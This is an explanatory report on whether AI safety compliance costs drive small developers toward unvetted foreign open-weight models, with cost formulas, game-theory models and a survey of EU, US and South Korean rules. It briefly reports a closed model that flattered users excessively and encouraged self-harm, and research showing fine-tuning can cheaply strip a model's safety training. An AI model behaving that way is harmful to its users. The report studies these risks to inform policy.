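# AI safety compliance costs and the shift to unvetted open-weight models

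## What is the claim, and what does one need to know to judge it?

Governments have begun to write safety rules for artificial intelligence (AI), and complying with them costs money. A firm may have to test its product, keep records of how it works, assess its effects on the public or pay an outside auditor. Some start-up founders, investors and officials argue that small firms, and firms in poorer countries, cannot afford this and so turn to foreign AI models that anyone can download and that have weaker protections against misuse. Nearly all of these models come from Chinese companies. If the argument is right, the rules make AI less safe.

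The argument concerns a choice between suppliers, so it helps to know what the suppliers sell.

### How a small developer gets a model

A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots and coding assistants, consists mainly of a very long list of numbers, called weights, that determine its output for a given input. A company trains the model by repeatedly adjusting these numbers as the model processes enormous amounts of text. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review guided by more than 100 experts, leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop.

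Few small firms train a model from scratch. Guido Appenzeller, a partner at the Californian venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), explains in *What Counts as an AI Startup?*, a conversation published by a16z, that even the start-ups in its portfolio that want their own model usually build on an existing one. In this report, a model developer trains a model from scratch, while a small developer is a start-up, small firm or public body that adapts somebody else's model or sells a product built on one. The public argument often blurs the two. Appenzeller's "startups" include a couple of doctoral students who raise more than $100 million to train a model, and their regulatory position has little in common with that of a firm selling a calendar assistant.

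The simplest way for a small developer to use a model is to rent a closed one, which stays on its maker's servers. The developer's software sends requests and receives answers over the internet, and the developer pays by the amount of text processed. OpenAI and Anthropic sell their strongest models this way.

A developer can also rent an open-weight model, one whose weights the maker has published so that anyone can download, run and alter them. (People often call these models "open source", though many makers keep the training data and some of the code private.) Large models need powerful hardware, so many small developers pay a host, a company that runs the model on its own servers and sells access. NPR's *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models* (2026) mentions two hosts, OpenRouter and Featherless, a San Francisco firm that offers about 30,000 models.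 Renting this way is much like renting a closed model, except that several hosts may sell the same one. The choice of host matters for privacy. In *Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford study of Chinese open-weight models, Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025) point out that many users will go straight to the Chinese maker's own service, which puts their data under that company's control and possibly in China. Using a trusted host outside China removes much of that risk.

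Finally, the developer can download the weights, run them on machines it controls, and fine-tune the model. Fine-tuning means training a model further on a smaller set of new examples so that it does a particular job better. Appenzeller's example is a start-up that fine-tunes an open-weight model on legal texts to make a model for lawyers.

### Where the safeguards sit

Safeguards are measures against harmful use. Developers build some into the model by training it to refuse certain requests. Others work outside the model, including filters that block dangerous questions or answers, monitoring of what customers do, and checks on who they are.

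The maker of a closed model controls all of these. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models. After OpenAI updated its closed model GPT-4o in April 2025, outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and the company restored the earlier version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month.

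When a host runs an open-weight model, the trained-in refusals come with the weights, and the host chooses any other safeguards. The host can filter and monitor as strictly as OpenAI does, but a customer who dislikes this can move to another host and keep the same model.

A developer that downloads a model's weights decides which safeguards to keep. Casper and colleagues note that anyone who holds the model can trivially switch off an outside filter. Fine-tuning can also remove trained-in refusals, and people have already shared thousands of text models altered for that purpose. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a paper from the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, cites research in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safety training through harmless-looking changes, which standard tests often failed to catch. Accidental weakening is arguably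 more relevant to the claim about small developers, since most start-ups have no wish to build anything dangerous.

Closed models have weaknesses too. Qi and colleagues (2024) used OpenAI's own fine-tuning service to undo the safety training of one of its closed models with ten examples, at a cost of under 20 cents. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites this experiment. Still, a company that sells fine-tuning can watch how customers use the service and stop selling it.

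Nobody can recall released weights, because every copy works as well as the original. Sites such as Hugging Face, the main public library of open-weight models, can take a model down, which hinders casual misusers according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Takedowns don't affect copies already stored or posted elsewhere. The maker also cannot ensure that users install a corrected version. Licence terms are a weak substitute. Özcan and colleagues mention allegations that Chinese military users adopted Meta's open-weight models although the licence forbade it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* treats misuse of open-weight models as a shared international problem because weights released in one country can be copied in any other.

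An open-weight model can be vetted or unvetted. A model is vetted if somebody has tested it for dangerous capabilities and for the strength of its safeguards, and the tester publishes the result or answers to a regulator. It is unvetted if no such test is known, though it may still be harmless. OpenAI tested its open-weight models by retraining them for harmful purposes, and reported that even these versions stayed below its threshold for high capability. Outsiders can also examine open-weight models in ways they cannot examine closed ones.

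### The claim in five links

A fixed compliance cost stays the same however much a firm sells, while a variable one grows with sales. If a legal review costs €50,000, that is €5,000 per customer for a firm with ten customers and half a cent per customer for a firm with ten million. If an identity check costs €1 per customer, both firms pay the same rate. Appenzeller describes start-ups of seven people, most with doctorates in computer science and none with legal training, for whom writing a single impact report would be a serious delay. A large company can give the same report to its lawyers.

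The claim that safety rules backfire through small developers then comes apart into five links:

1. AI safety rules impose costs that do not shrink with the size of the firm.
2. Small developers have to pay those costs.
3. The cost depends on which model the firm uses, so a firm can lower it by switching.
4. The firms that switch go to foreign open-weight models, rather than to a domestic open-weight model or another closed one.
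5. Those models are less safe in use, by enough to outweigh what the rules gain.

If any one link fails, the claim fails, though a fair complaint may remain. If the first two links hold and the third does not, the rules burden small firms, which might be a good reason to change them, but they don't cause anyone to switch models. The third link is easy to overlook. For example, if a law requires an impact report on every hiring tool, and the report costs the same whichever model the tool uses, the law makes hiring tools more expensive without favouring any model.

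The fifth link is a comparison between the total safety a rule adds to products that stay with a safeguarded model and the total safety lost on products that move to a foreign open-weight model. If 5 products in 100 move, the loss on each must be more than 19 times the gain on each of the other 95 for the rule to do net harm. If half move, the loss only has to be larger than the gain. This arithmetic is only a rough guide to how much the result depends on the share that moves, because real harms are uneven and one disaster can outweigh a thousand small improvements.

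The effect on safety also depends on whose behaviour changes. A criminal can download a Chinese model whether or not a start-up in Ohio builds a calendar assistant on it. The loss in the fifth link is therefore mainly to the safety of the start-up's own product and users, though extra demand may also encourage further releases.

### Who makes the argument, and who doubts it

In the United States the argument comes mostly from people who found or fund start-ups. A commentary in Fortune argues that a three-person team building a hiring tool often faces the same baseline duties as a thousand-person firm, and cites a driverless-vehicle start-up whose compliance costs exceeded $344,000 per project against a budget of $10,000. It concludes that state AI laws give foreign competitors an advantage. This is an argument for the first two links, but the commentary does not argue that American firms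 start using Chinese models, and that does not follow from its conclusion.

Ramaswamy and Perault (2026) come closer in *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI*, written for Andreessen Horowitz. In their account, official suspicion of open models after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 deterred American companies from publishing weights, and many developers now choose Chinese models as a result. Unlike in the five-link claim, the small developer here pays no compliance cost but lacks a good American model to download. They offer this explanation as a likely influence and do not measure it. Andreessen Horowitz invests in the companies that would have to obey the rules, which is some reason to want numbers, though not to dismiss the argument. Appenzeller's options for a start-up that has to deal with an impact report are to hire people, bring in an outside firm, keep out of the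 regulated market or accept the delay, and they do not include moving to a foreign model.

Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, writes about the Global South. Most countries lack the chips to train advanced models, so their public bodies typically either run small models on ordinary servers or send their data to a foreign provider. Gomes argues that if governments restrict open-weight models without offering a supervised alternative, people will turn to informal channels and to suppliers outside Western regulation. Almost all of the argument concerns restricted access. Gomes mentions compliance costs in only one sentence, which warns that overly detailed rules, in this case proposed controls built into AI chips, could push users towards ungoverned alternatives. Gomes also accepts that limits on access can reduce real risks in some contexts.

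One of the main replies from doubters is that small firms are mostly exempt. Matt Perault, Andreessen Horowitz's head of AI policy, says in the conversation with Appenzeller that lawmakers tell him their bills don't target small companies, or that they cover only the handful of firms building the most advanced models. As the two describe California's disclosure law, its strictest category starts at $500 million in annual revenue. They object that one company reached that level in about 15 months with a small staff. The threshold may be unfair to that company, but a company with that much revenue is very different from a seven-person startup. Laws aimed at particular products, such as hiring tools, can still affect small firms because they can apply to whoever sells the product.

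The other reply is that firms switch because the foreign models are cheaper.

### The drift and its look-alikes

The drift occurs when compliance costs cause small developers to move from safeguarded models to less safeguarded foreign open-weight models. Developers can make the same move for other reasons, so it counts as drift only if compliance costs caused it.

Price alone can lead firms to switch to open-weight models. Lindy.ai, a San Francisco start-up that makes assistants for email and calendars, moved all its traffic from Anthropic's models to the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4 in June 2026. Its founder, Flo Crivello, told NPR that the Anthropic bill had been larger than payroll for more than two dozen employees, and that DeepSeek was "just 10x cheaper". Regulation did not come up. A bill for using a model grows with use, so it is hardest on firms that use the model heavily, while a fixed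 compliance cost is hardest on firms with the fewest customers to spread it over. One would therefore expect the smallest firms to switch first if compliance costs were the main cause, and the heaviest users to switch first if price were.

Losing access to a closed model can also push developers toward open-weight ones. In June 2026, a US government order barring foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's closed models led the company to disable both for every customer (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). Fortune (2026) reported that access returned about two weeks later. A foreign developer that then switches to a downloaded model is protecting itself against another loss of access. The maker's power to withdraw a closed model helps protect the public, but it is also a business risk for customers.

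Evidence that start-ups depend on Chinese models is therefore not yet evidence of the drift. *Startups urge Trump not to ban Chinese open-weight AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in July 2026 nearly 200 American start-ups, with the start-up investor Y Combinator among the signatories, asked the Trump administration to use targeted safeguards instead of banning Chinese open-weight models. They warned that a ban would kill hundreds of companies. Their request is equally consistent with all three causes.

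It can be hard to tell whether AI safety compliance costs caused a firm to switch. Kulp (2026), in *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches*, found that open-weight models were far from the norm in large companies but more popular in highly regulated industries. Compliance costs might explain this pattern, but it could equally be that a bank or hospital wants to keep its records on its own servers, which a downloaded model allows. In that case, the rules behind the choice concern privacy, not AI safety. The test in each case is whether the firm would have stayed with its safeguarded model if the AI safety rules had cost it nothing.

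## How could a fixed cost change which model a small developer uses?

Suppose a start-up sells software that drafts letters for estate agents, and it could build the product on either of two models. Model A is a safeguarded model, most likely a closed one that the start-up rents. Model B is a foreign open-weight model. With no safety rule in place, the start-up picks the model that earns it the higher margin per unit. A unit is one customer for one month, and the margin is the price that customer pays minus the cost of serving them, including the bill for the model. The margin per unit is mA with model A and mB with model B, and the start-up sells q units a year.

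Now a government brings in a safety rule. Complying costs the start-up a fixed sum each year, FA if its product runs on model A and FB if it runs on model B. Its yearly profit is mA × q − FA with model A and mB × q − FB with model B, so model B is the better choice when

FA − FB > (mA − mB) × q

If building on the foreign model B has a lower fixed compliance cost than building on the safeguarded model A, but also gives a start-up a lower margin, the better choice depends on the start-up's size. The margin lost by choosing B grows with sales, while the compliance saving stays the same. The start-up therefore does better with B below a certain level of sales and with A above it. That level equals the difference in compliance costs divided by the difference in margins.

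As a hypothetical example, if complying costs €100,000 a year with model A and €20,000 with model B, and the margin per unit before compliance costs is €1.00 with A and €0.60 with B, a developer earns more with A only above 200,000 units a year. At that volume, the extra €0.40 per unit equals the extra €80,000 in compliance costs.

| Units sold per year | Profit with A | Profit with B | What the firm does |
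|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | −€80,000 | −€8,000 | closes |
| 50,000 | −€50,000 | €10,000 | picks B |
| 150,000 | €50,000 | €70,000 | picks B |
| 200,000 | €100,000 | €100,000 | indifferent |
| 500,000 | €400,000 | €280,000 | picks A |

Without the rule, all five firms would use model A, which earns 40 cents more per unit than B. Under the rule, two of them move to B. The firm selling 50,000 units would lose money if it complied with model A, so it survives only because B exists. The firm selling 150,000 units could afford to comply with A, but it moves because B leaves it €20,000 better off. Bringing the larger firm back to A would take a little over €20,000 a year, and bringing back the smaller one would take more than €60,000.

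The volume below which firms would switch models depends heavily on the difference in margins. If model A earned only €0.10 more per unit, firms with fewer than 800,000 units would switch, but if it earned €2 more, only those with fewer than 40,000 would. Predicting how many firms will switch therefore requires a decent estimate of that difference, which is probably harder to get than an estimate of compliance costs because it depends on how much customers will pay for a better product.

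### Why would the two models carry different costs?

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes regulatory arbitrage as firms relocating to avoid stricter rules. When the start-up switches to an unvetted open-weight model, it stays where it is, under the same regulator, and changes only its supplier. So it isn't obvious why complying should cost €100,000 with one model and €20,000 with the other.

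Duties on the company that makes a model are a weak explanation for a start-up's choice of model, because they affect the start-up mainly through the price. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, considers a regulator that shifts part of the liability for accidents from the firms using a model to the company that makes it. The maker raises its fees to match, and everyone's profits and safety spending stay the same. If the maker of model A spends €10 million a year on compliance and sells a billion units, it can recover the money by charging one cent more per unit, and model A is still 39 cents ahead.

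Compliance costs differ between models only if the start-up's own paperwork depends on which model its product uses. A law could, for example, require extra reports from anyone who builds on a model trained with more than a set amount of computation. Gomes points out that open-weight models small enough to run on local machines may fall below the thresholds that trigger the heaviest obligations in the EU AI Act. Those obligations fall on the model's maker, though, so a lower-compute model saves a small developer work only if the maker of a larger one would pass some of its obligations on. The maker of a closed model might do that by requiring business customers to document how they use it. A company that has only published a model's weights has no such control over its users.

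Costs that grow with sales can have the same effect, and they affect large firms too. Suppose the maker of model A has to check every customer's identity, and the start-up ends up paying €0.50 per unit for this. The margin on model A falls from €1.00 to €0.50, below the €0.60 available on model B, so firms of every size now do better with B. A rule with low fixed costs can still cause many firms to switch if it adds a charge to each sale on only one model.

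### Exit, cheaper models and missing paperwork

People often shorten the argument to "fixed costs hurt small firms". That can be true while the drift is zero, or even runs backwards.

If an impact report costs the same whichever model a hiring tool uses, as in the earlier example, FA and FB are equal, say €100,000 each. There is no cost gap, so nobody leaves model A, but firms that sell fewer than 100,000 units a year close or never open, because their €1.00 margin per unit doesn't cover the report. The effect on safety depends on where their customers go. Some will buy from a larger firm that complies, and others may paste their documents into whatever free chatbot they already use.

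Now suppose model B earns more than model A because its lower running costs outweigh any loss of quality. The assistant-maker Lindy.ai, which moved to DeepSeek because of its Anthropic bill, seems to be in this position. If mB is €1.40 and mA is €1.00, the right-hand side of the formula is negative, and the inequality holds for any number of sales even with no compliance costs. Every firm therefore picks model B before any rule exists, and a later rule with an €80,000 cost gap doesn't change any firm's choice.

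*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), a study of what companies charge for running language models, finds that each major open-source release led to measurable price cuts by closed competitors. Those cuts raise the margin on model A and move the market back towards the first example. The study also finds that prices differ by a factor of 200 among one company's models, so a firm that finds a closed model too expensive can often switch to a cheap one from the same company.

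The remaining possibility is that compliance costs more with model B. Many rules require a firm to provide evidence about the model underneath its product, such as how the maker tested it, what it was trained on and where it fails. The maker of model A may already have a standard document containing this evidence. If model B came with only a short technical note, the start-up has to commission the tests itself. An exemption can cause this by accident. *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) notes that the EU AI Act exempts open-source models from disclosure and documentation requirements, unless their makers earn money from them. If a regulator still expects a small developer to know what those documents would have contained, the developer has to do some of the work that the maker was exempted from.

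If the figures from the first example are swapped, FA is €20,000 and FB is €100,000. If model A also has the higher margin, nobody uses model B. If model B's margin is 40 cents higher, a firm has to sell 200,000 units a year to recover the extra €80,000 in paperwork costs, so large firms choose model B, the foreign model, and small firms stay with model A, the safeguarded one. A regulator that requires documents is therefore enough to reverse the original result.

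### The cost of moving

The formula assumes the start-up is choosing its first model. A firm already using model A has written its instructions, tests and workarounds for that model, and some of this work is useless with another one. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) analyze this problem over two periods in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*. In the first period, the firm that builds the product, which they call the deployer, adapts an established maker's model, and adapting it gets cheaper with experience. In the second period a rival model appears, and the deployer weighs switching to it against losing that experience.

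The cost of moving to another model, spread over the years in which the move pays off, adds a term S to the right-hand side of the formula. If S is €20,000 a year, the switching point for a firm already on model A drops from 200,000 units to 150,000. A new start-up selling 170,000 units would choose model B, while an identical firm already on model A would stay. Compliance costs should therefore affect new firms' choices first, and surveys of established firms may not show the effect for a while. S is probably not always very large, since Lindy.ai moved all its traffic.

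Xu and colleagues also consider how the established maker would respond. Where experience makes a deployer reluctant enough to switch, the maker does best by charging a low fee at the start, so that the deployer builds up experience and stays. In an extension, the deployer can carry its experience over to the rival's model, which makes it harder for the maker to keep the deployer. Both results are relevant to mA − mB, which is partly set by companies that want to prevent the switch.

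### Breaking the rule instead

A start-up can also keep model A and ignore the rule. The expected cost is the chance of being caught multiplied by the sum of the fine and the damage to the firm's reputation. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) works through this choice for a firm with data-protection duties. Complying costs the firm 100 million rupees a year. The maximum fine is 2.5 billion, the reputational loss is another billion, and the combined chance that a breach occurs and the authority detects and punishes it is 15 per cent. Breaking the rule therefore has an expected cost of 525 million rupees, so the firm complies, and it would do so at any chance above about 3 per cent. With fines that large, compliance depends mostly on how often the authority catches firms that break the rule.

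The letter-drafting start-up faces much smaller sums. If the fine and lost reputation would cost it €500,000 and the chance of being caught is 5 per cent a year, the expected penalty is €25,000. That is far below the €100,000 cost of complying with model A and only a little above the €20,000 for model B. Moving to B would save €5,000, which isn't worth losing 40 cents on every unit. Every firm in the table that can stay in business now keeps model A and breaks the law.

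The effective cost of using model A is the compliance cost or the expected penalty, whichever is lower. If the chance of being caught is 10 per cent, the expected penalty is €50,000, the fixed-cost gap between the models is €30,000, and only firms below 75,000 units move to model B. The shift reaches its full size when the chance of being caught reaches 20 per cent. The argument that safety rules drive firms to unvetted models is therefore strongest when the regulator enforces them well, because under lax enforcement some firms would keep using safeguarded models and break the rules.

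A small firm can't lose more than it owns, so a fine that would bankrupt it several times over deters it no more than one that would bankrupt it once. Business customers may also refuse to buy from a firm that can't prove it complies, which works like a fine with a much higher chance of the firm being caught.

Breaking the rule may also be easier to hide with model B, because a firm that runs downloaded weights on its own machines has no outside maker monitoring its traffic. If the chance of being caught were 5 per cent with model A and 1 per cent with model B, the expected penalty would be €20,000 lower with B, and firms selling fewer than 50,000 units would switch to B to break the rule more cheaply. This is still part of the drift, since the rule caused the switch, but lighter paperwork for those firms would stop it only if it made complying cheaper than hiding.

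### How much switching can a rule survive?

The trade-off between products that stay and products that move also reduces to a formula. Let r be the fall in risk for each product that stays on a safeguarded model, d the rise in risk for each product that moves to a less safeguarded one, and s the share that moves. The total gain is (1 − s) × r and the total loss is s × d. The rule reduces risk overall as long as the gain is larger, which rearranges to

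s < r / (r + d)

If r is 2 and d is 6, the limit is 2/8, or 25 per cent. Suppose there are 100 products. If 10 move, the gain from the 90 that stay is 90 × 2 = 180 and the loss from those that move is 10 × 6 = 60, so the rule reduces risk overall. If 25 move, the gain and loss are both 150. If 40 move, the gain is 120 and the loss is 240, so having no rule would have been better. The limit depends only on the ratio of d to r, so it is the same whether risk is measured in incidents per year or euros of damage.

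A rule that achieves little has a low limit. If r were 0.5 instead of 2, the limit would fall to under 8 per cent. Making a rule stricter raises r and therefore the limit, but it usually also raises compliance costs and therefore s. Whether this helps depends on whether the limit or s rises faster, and answering that requires data on both.

The result also depends on whether s is a share of firms or of units sold. In the original example the small firms switch, and there can be many of them with few customers between them. Suppose 60 firms sell 100,000 units each and 40 sell a million each, and the small firms all move to model B while the large ones all stay. By number of firms, s is 60 per cent and the rule appears to fail badly. By units sold, s is 6 million out of 46 million, or 13 per cent, and the rule passes comfortably. Units are the better measure for harms that grow with use, such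 as bad advice to customers. The number of firms may be better for harms that need only one careless firm, such as a leak of everything its customers typed in.

Firms that close belong in neither group. If nobody takes over their customers, their risk disappears, which is a safety benefit of the rule even if the closures harm the economy. Firms that chose model B for its price don't belong in s either.

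The loss d will also vary widely between products. A tool that drafts letters for estate agents might lose almost nothing by moving to a model with weaker refusals, while one that gives medical advice could lose a lot. If the products that switch are mostly harmless, the true limit on s is much higher than the one calculated from a single average d.

### Formal models of safety rules and open models

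Several researchers have used game theory to model how a rule changes what AI firms do. In these models, each player picks its best move given what the others will do. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) show in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* that a rule aimed at small developers can reduce safety even if nobody changes supplier.

The game has two firms. The generalist makes a general-purpose model, and the specialist adapts it for a particular market, such as hospitals. A regulator first announces a minimum level of safety for the specialist, the generalist or both. The generalist then decides how much to invest in safety and performance. The specialist sees the result and either adds its own investment or drops out, in which case both firms earn nothing. If the specialist stays, the two share the revenue.

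In the simplest version, the generalist and the specialist invest only in safety. Revenue equals the final level of safety, and each firm's cost is the square of the safety it adds. If they split the revenue equally and there is no rule, the generalist brings safety to 0.25 and the specialist adds another 0.25, for a total of 0.50. Each firm makes a profit of 0.1875.

Now the regulator requires the specialist to reach 0.49. The generalist knows that the specialist must reach 0.49 to sell anything, so it invests nothing and leaves the specialist to do all the work. The product's safety falls from 0.50 to 0.49. The generalist's profit rises to 0.245 and the specialist's drops to about 0.005, just enough to keep it from quitting. Any minimum between 0.375 and 0.50 reduces safety in the same way, so a minimum of 0.38 brings it down to 0.38. With a minimum below 0.375, the generalist does better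 by carrying on as before.

In Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, Laufer compares this to food inspection. If the law makes restaurants inspect every ingredient and puts no duty on suppliers, the suppliers have less reason to check their own food. According to the article, the model doesn't measure the effect of any existing law.

Rules on both firms can do much better. If the generalist has to reach 0.5 and the specialist 1.0, safety doubles from 0.50 to 1.0 and each firm earns 0.25, more than with no rule. A promise between the firms wouldn't have achieved this, because the specialist would have gained by cutting back at the last step, and the generalist would have expected that. In the revised version of the paper, Laufer and colleagues prove that some minimum requirement will backfire whenever costs are quadratic (rising with the square of the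 investment, as above) and both firms would have invested in safety and performance anyway. A rule that covers only the generalist never backfires.

The result depends on the specialist being unable to switch models. A real start-up whose profit had fallen from 0.1875 to 0.005 would quickly start looking at other models. The game also assumes that a specialist can add safety but never remove it. Laufer and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that fine-tuning can weaken safety, especially with open weights, and they leave this for later work. Their mechanism is therefore separate from the shift to unvetted open-weight models. The problem in their game is a safety minimum that is set too low and applied to the wrong firm, whereas the shift comes from paperwork that costs too much on one model and not on the other. A regulator could easily make both mistakes at once.

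Qiu and colleagues, who include all three people who wrote the backfiring paper, study a rule that favours open models. The players are again a generalist and a specialist. The regulator sets how open a model must be to count as "open source", on a scale from fully closed to fully open, and a penalty for models that fall short. The penalty represents the compliance costs that open models avoid. The two firms then bargain over how to share revenue, the generalist chooses how open to make its model, and the specialist fine-tunes it. Openness makes fine-tuning cheaper for the specialist, but the specialist must then pay to run the model. The generalist loses licence income and pays to document and release the model, but saves on hosting and gains some reputation.

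The generalist is indifferent between staying closed and opening up when the penalty p satisfies

p = θ × (δα₁ + α₀ − εα₁ − cα₁)

Here θ is how open a model must be to qualify, δ is the generalist's share of revenue, α₀ is the model's performance at release, α₁ is its performance after fine-tuning, ε is the reputation gained per unit of performance, and c is the cost of hosting. The bracket is the generalist's net loss from full openness, which is lost income plus release costs, minus reputation gains and hosting savings. If the penalty is below this level, the generalist pays it and keeps the model closed, and both firms are worse off. If the penalty is above it, the generalist opens the model just enough to qualify. Both firms can then gain if the model was weak at release, because the specialist improves it a lot, but if it was strong, the specialist gains at the generalist's expense.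 If the penalty and the definition are both very strict, the generalist withdraws the model.

A legal exemption for openness affects which open-weight models exist, so a small developer that wants to leave model A might find a domestic alternative to the foreign one. Qiu and colleagues treat openness as good in itself and leave out safety risks, so their results can't show whether such an exemption makes anyone safer.

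Neither game includes a foreign supplier beyond the regulator's reach, or many small firms with different sales. Tsoy's model is closer, with one model provider and several competing firms that buy from it. The firms invest in safety because accidents cost them money. A weak minimum does no harm in this model, because it changes nothing if it is below what the firms already choose and raises total safety investment if it is above. Tsoy suggests that Laufer and colleagues get a different answer because they use a simpler cost function and don't model competition between the firms. Very strict rules can still do damage in Tsoy's model, by making firms give up on AI or driving the provider out of the market.

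In an appendix, Tsoy gives the firms an open-weight model to fall back on. If they stay with the provider, this option lowers their fee and leaves safety investment unchanged. A firm that switched would generally end up with less safety, because no provider would be investing on behalf of all its customers. This is a reason to expect d to be positive even if the open-weight model is respectable.

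However, two of Tsoy's assumptions rule out the drift. The firms in the main model are identical, so they would all switch or all stay. The regulator bears the administrative cost of auditing, so the firms have no fixed compliance cost to avoid by switching.

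## Which developers do AI safety rules cover?

Compliance costs can push a start-up towards a foreign open-weight model only if the start-up has duties of its own and using that model would reduce them. As of December 2026, the main AI laws fall into two groups. The first applies to companies that train large models, usually above a compute threshold, which is a set amount of training computation measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). The second applies to anyone who sells or uses AI for particular purposes, such as hiring, regardless of which model they use.

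| Rule | Whom it binds | Threshold | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Model makers | About 10²³ FLOP | 2 August 2025, with fines from 2 August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, models with "systemic risk" | Model makers | 10²⁵ FLOP, or a Commission decision | Same dates |
| EU AI Act, transparency | Sellers and professional users | None | 2 August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Mostly sellers | A listed sensitive use | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 inside regulated products |
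| California, SB 53 | Model makers | 10²⁶ FLOP, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | The largest model makers | 10²⁶ FLOP and $500 million in revenue | 1 January 2027 |
| Colorado's AI law | Sellers and users of decision tools | A decision about jobs, credit, housing and the like | 30 June 2026 in the 2024 act as postponed, January 2027 in the 2026 rewrite |
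| South Korea, AI Basic Act | Makers and sellers | None for basic duties, 10²⁶ FLOP for safety duties | 22 January 2026 |

### Model duties in the EU

Most duties under the EU AI Act fall on providers, who place AI models or products on the market, rather than on deployers, who use them professionally. According to the law firm Steptoe, the European Commission's guidelines count a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. Its provider must document it, publish a summary of the training data and have a policy for obeying EU copyright law. Above 10²⁵ FLOP, the Act presumes that the model poses systemic risk. The provider must then notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce the risks it finds and report serious incidents. The provider can contest this classification, and the Commission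 can also apply it to models below that threshold.

Under the guidelines, a firm that alters somebody else's model becomes its provider if the change is significant. The rough test is whether the alteration used more than a third of the computation that went into the original. Fine-tuning by a start-up uses far less. A common rule of thumb puts training at six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word), so fine-tuning a model of 70 billion parameters on 100 million tokens takes about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. If the original training took 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the threshold is 10²⁴, about 24,000 times higher. If the firm can't find out the original figure, which is a real possibility with Chinese models, the threshold is a third of 10²³ or of 10²⁵ FLOP, depending on the kind of model. Even the lower of these is about 800 times what the start-up used.

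According to Steptoe, developers of open-weight models are exempt from preparing technical documentation for regulators and for firms that build on the model if they let anyone use, change and redistribute it, do not charge for it in any form, and publish the weights, the architecture and information on how to use it. They must still provide the training-data summary and the copyright policy, and they lose the exemption if the model poses systemic risk.

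### Product duties in the EU

The heaviest product duties apply to high-risk systems, which include AI used in hiring, education, migration control and access to essential services such as credit. Slaughter and May's *The EU AI Act* (2026), a briefing from a London law firm, lists duties including risk management, technical documentation, event logs and human oversight. The provider must also assess whether the system conforms to the rules, and can often do this itself.

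These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. Nine days earlier, the EU published Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed them. According to a summary by the Spanish law firm Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), stand-alone systems have until 2 December 2027, and systems built into products that already fall under EU safety law have until 2 August 2028. No small developer has had to meet the high-risk duties yet, so a firm that changed models in 2026 may have been preparing for them but was not escaping existing costs of complying with them.

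A system lawfully on the market before the new duties take effect for it can stay there without meeting them, as long as its design doesn't change significantly. This could discourage developers from switching models. If a hiring tool went on sale in 2026 and its maker replaces the underlying model in 2028, a regulator might well call that a significant change, and all the duties would then apply. The firm would do better to switch before December 2027 or not at all.

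The regulation also extends some existing relief for small and medium-sized firms to a new category, the small mid-cap. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) defines this as a firm too big to count as small or medium-sized, with fewer than 750 staff and either a turnover of up to €150 million or a balance sheet of up to €129 million. Such firms get simpler documentation, lighter expectations for their quality management, priority access to regulators' test programmes and lower caps on fines. Nothing changes for a firm of 12 or 40 people, which already had the same relief. The cap on fines matters most to the smallest firms. The maximum fine for breaking the high-risk rules is €15 million or 3 per cent of turnover, and the lower figure applies to small firms, so one with a turnover of €5 million would pay at most €150,000.

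Other rules already apply to ordinary start-ups. Since August 2026, providers must make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system, and must put machine-readable marks on generated content. Systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to add the marks. A ban also took effect that day on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. Cuatrecasas notes that the ban covers a provider that never intended such use, if the output is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider hasn't taken reasonable technical measures against it. A start-up offering image generation on an open-weight model with weak safeguards would have to add its own.

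### The United States and South Korea

California's SB 53 applies to frontier developers, meaning those that have themselves used, or plan to use, more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train a model. They must publish a report with each new model of that size and report critical safety incidents to the state. Frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a safety framework. A firm that fine-tunes a very large model isn't covered, because its own computation falls far below the threshold. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 and the legislature then amended to resemble California's law, covers only the largest developers and takes effect in January 2027.

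Colorado regulates AI according to how it is used. Its 2024 act put duties on both sellers and users of AI tools that play a substantial part in decisions about matters such as jobs, housing or credit. Users with fewer than 50 staff could skip some of the paperwork, but sellers had no such exemption. Legislators postponed the act to 30 June 2026, then moved to replace it with a narrower law, starting in January 2027, that relies more on telling people about automated decisions than on impact assessments. Under both versions, the duties depend on the kind of decision the tool is used for, so a seller can't reduce them by changing models.

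Federal law could still override the states' laws. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed moratorium on state AI rules. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal state laws, so they remain in force until Congress overrides them or a court blocks them. In September 2026 Slaughter and May described the federal approach as lighter than the states', with a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government early access to their most advanced models.

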